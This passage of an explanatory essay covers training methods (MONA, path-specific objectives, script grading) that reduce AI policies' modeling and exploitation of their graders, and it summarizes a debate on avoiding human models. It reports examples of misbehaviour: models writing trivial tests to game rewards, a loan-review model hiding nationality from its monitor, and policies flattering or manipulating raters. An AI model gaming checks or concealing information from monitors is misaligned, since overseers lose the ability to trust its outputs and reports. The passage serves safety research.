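Steering can come closer to erasure. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a form of steering designed to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE if the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Even then, a nonlinear predictor might recover the concept, and steering would leave the weights that produced it unchanged.

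### Letting a script check the answers

If removing a policy's information about its judge is impractical, a developer can try to make that information useless. For the light bulb question, a grading script that accepts 16.7 and rejects 6 gives no reward for polished writing. The policy may still encode the fact that hurried readers like tidy paragraphs, but training no longer rewards it for using that fact to get a wrong answer accepted.

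The policy can still gain by modeling the script. A program that handles only the inputs in a known set of tests will pass them, and the experiments with o3 and Claude show that policies reason about what automatic graders check. This reasoning can require little knowledge of people, so replacing human verdicts can reduce human modeling without reducing grader modeling. The grader gaps of Redwood Research's cheating models also suggested that learning to exploit tests may make a policy more attentive to graders in general. For many tasks, such as declining a request tactfully, nobody can write an adequate script.

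### Approving one step at a time

In longer tasks, a policy can take an early action that makes a later check easier to pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method to prevent this. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors an action according to its immediate reward plus the rewards expected later. With MONA, training favors an action according to

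r_MONA = r^I + r^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

In one MONA experiment, a model first writes tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The first step earns a reward if the tests are valid, however little they cover. Suppose valid tests earn 1 point and a program that passes them earns another. If thorough tests lead to success half the time and easy tests always do, then under ordinary reinforcement learning the thorough tests are worth 1.5 points and the easy ones 2. Under MONA, the later point does not count toward the first step. If the overseer adds 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.1 for easy ones, they are worth 1.8 and 1.1, so training favors the thorough tests.

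This experiment used a model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA received a lower measured reward but did much better on high-quality tests it had not seen. In another experiment, a model reviewing loan applications had to summarize each one without mentioning the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training, unlike MONA, taught the model to hide the nationality in the summary in a form that the monitor missed.

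Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives the policy an incentive to control its present and future situations and rewards, while MONA limits this incentive to the present. But the present includes the overseer's approval, so the policy can still gain by making a bad action look promising. MONA would not help with the bulb question, because a polished wrong answer gets approval in a single step. MONA could even make a model of the overseer more valuable, since human forecasts replace some of the feedback from real outcomes. Letting the policy argue for its action before the overseer decides can make the problem worse.

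MONA also prevents the policy from learning good strategies that the overseer does not understand. In 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer using MONA would probably have given that move a low score. Farquhar and colleagues recommended the method for possible future systems with strongly superhuman abilities, not for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

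### Ignoring the reward from changing people

MONA cuts off the effects of an action on all later steps. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) cut off only the effects that pass through certain parts of the world. They call a part "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their method calculates the reward an action would earn if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action.

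In the simplest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, whom the agent can push into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. The path-specific objective calculates every reward as if the person were still on the path. The short path then earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

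The agent still tracks the person and uses that information, but it gains nothing by changing the person's position. For a chatbot, the delicate state could be its users' tastes. A chatbot that gradually taught people to enjoy flattery would get no reward for the change, because rewards would be calculated as if their tastes had stayed the same. It could still flatter those who enjoyed flattery to begin with. Calculating rewards with a frozen model of people's preferences is a special case of the method, so a reward model that stays fixed while the policy trains gives some of the same protection.

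However, the developer cannot treat every human belief as delicate, because a rater approves of an answer based on what they believe about it. If the objective ignored every effect on those beliefs, A and B would get the same reward and the policy would learn nothing from the verdict.

The method also requires estimating what would have happened under the default action. For tasks with more than one step, experiments alone cannot determine this, so the developer needs a simulation or further assumptions about cause and effect. The delicate part must also be stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommendation system whose users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations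 changed preferences somewhat.

The three changes to the reward have different effects on the same behavior:

| What the policy does | Script that checks the answer | MONA | Path-specific objective that protects the rater's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a hurried rater a polished wrong answer | No reward | Still rewarded | Still rewarded |
| Wins a rater's trust now so that later answers get less scrutiny | No reward | No reward for the later effect | No reward for the later effect |
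| Writes a program that handles only the inputs the script tests | Still rewarded | Still rewarded if the script sets the reward for that step | Still rewarded |

### Whether to avoid human models altogether

Scott Garrabrant, a coauthor of *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), debated Rohin Shah of DeepMind in 2021 about whether researchers should do more to develop AI systems that model people very little. Garrabrant was thinking mainly of systems that work on science and engineering. Shah was later the senior author of the MONA paper.

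Shah argued that the amount of human modeling depends mostly on the task. A system that designs transistors will mainly learn about transistors, even if people judge its designs, whereas one that writes advertisements has to learn about people wherever its feedback comes from. Garrabrant replied that it also matters what people are judging. If they check only whether a transistor works, their feedback may reveal little about them. If they also judge how the system reasons, as in debate, their verdicts reflect their ideas about good reasoning, which the system can learn whatever the task.

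Shah largely accepted this and said he had begun with a stronger claim. Using numbers he admitted were made up, he guessed that judging the reasoning might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold but add only 1% in a marketing system. Both guesses are compatible with feedback that adds the same amount of information to each system, since nine extra units would turn one unit into ten but add only 1% to nine hundred. Later evidence suggests that the quality of the feedback also matters. Anthropic found more grader awareness in coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit, although pretraining had already given those models a lot of information about people.

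Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed since 2019. He now stressed that overseers may be unable to tell legitimate modeling of people from manipulation, since both draw on similar knowledge. Telling thoughts about physics from thoughts about people should be much easier, so overseers might be able to enforce a ban on all human modeling but not a ban on manipulation alone. Shah agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its task is close to manipulation, but he was more optimistic that people could do it. They discussed tools such as searching the network for concepts related to deception and checking what the system would have done in other situations.

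Recent audits support part of Garrabrant's argument, because Anthropic found it easier to detect that a model was aware of a grader than that it was exploiting one. But a ban on all human modeling makes sense only for a system with no good reason to think about people. In a chatbot, an alarm for thoughts about people would go off in nearly every conversation.

Such a ban would also limit what AI can do. A system without human models could not do many useful tasks, and Shah thought it would probably be uncompetitive. He accepted that AI can do some science this way, and gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. People would also lose some oversight. If they could not teach a system how to reason, or could not judge its reasoning, it would have to discover its own methods through a long search, and people might find these hard to understand. Garrabrant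 acknowledged this risk and was unsure whether it was larger than the risk from human models.

Shah thought the answer depended on how capable the system was. A system somewhat smarter than people would have trouble deceiving them if it knew little about them. A far more capable one might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about people, and it could do so quickly. Garrabrant saw systems that know little about people as a temporary measure. He hoped they could produce technology that would make a safer approach possible.

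Both thought the plan was unlikely to work. Garrabrant wanted more research on it because few people had studied it and no alternative satisfied him. Shah would not have put resources into it because he considered training with human oversight far more likely to succeed. He did favor steering AI toward work such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which he thought was largely a matter of coordination between developers.
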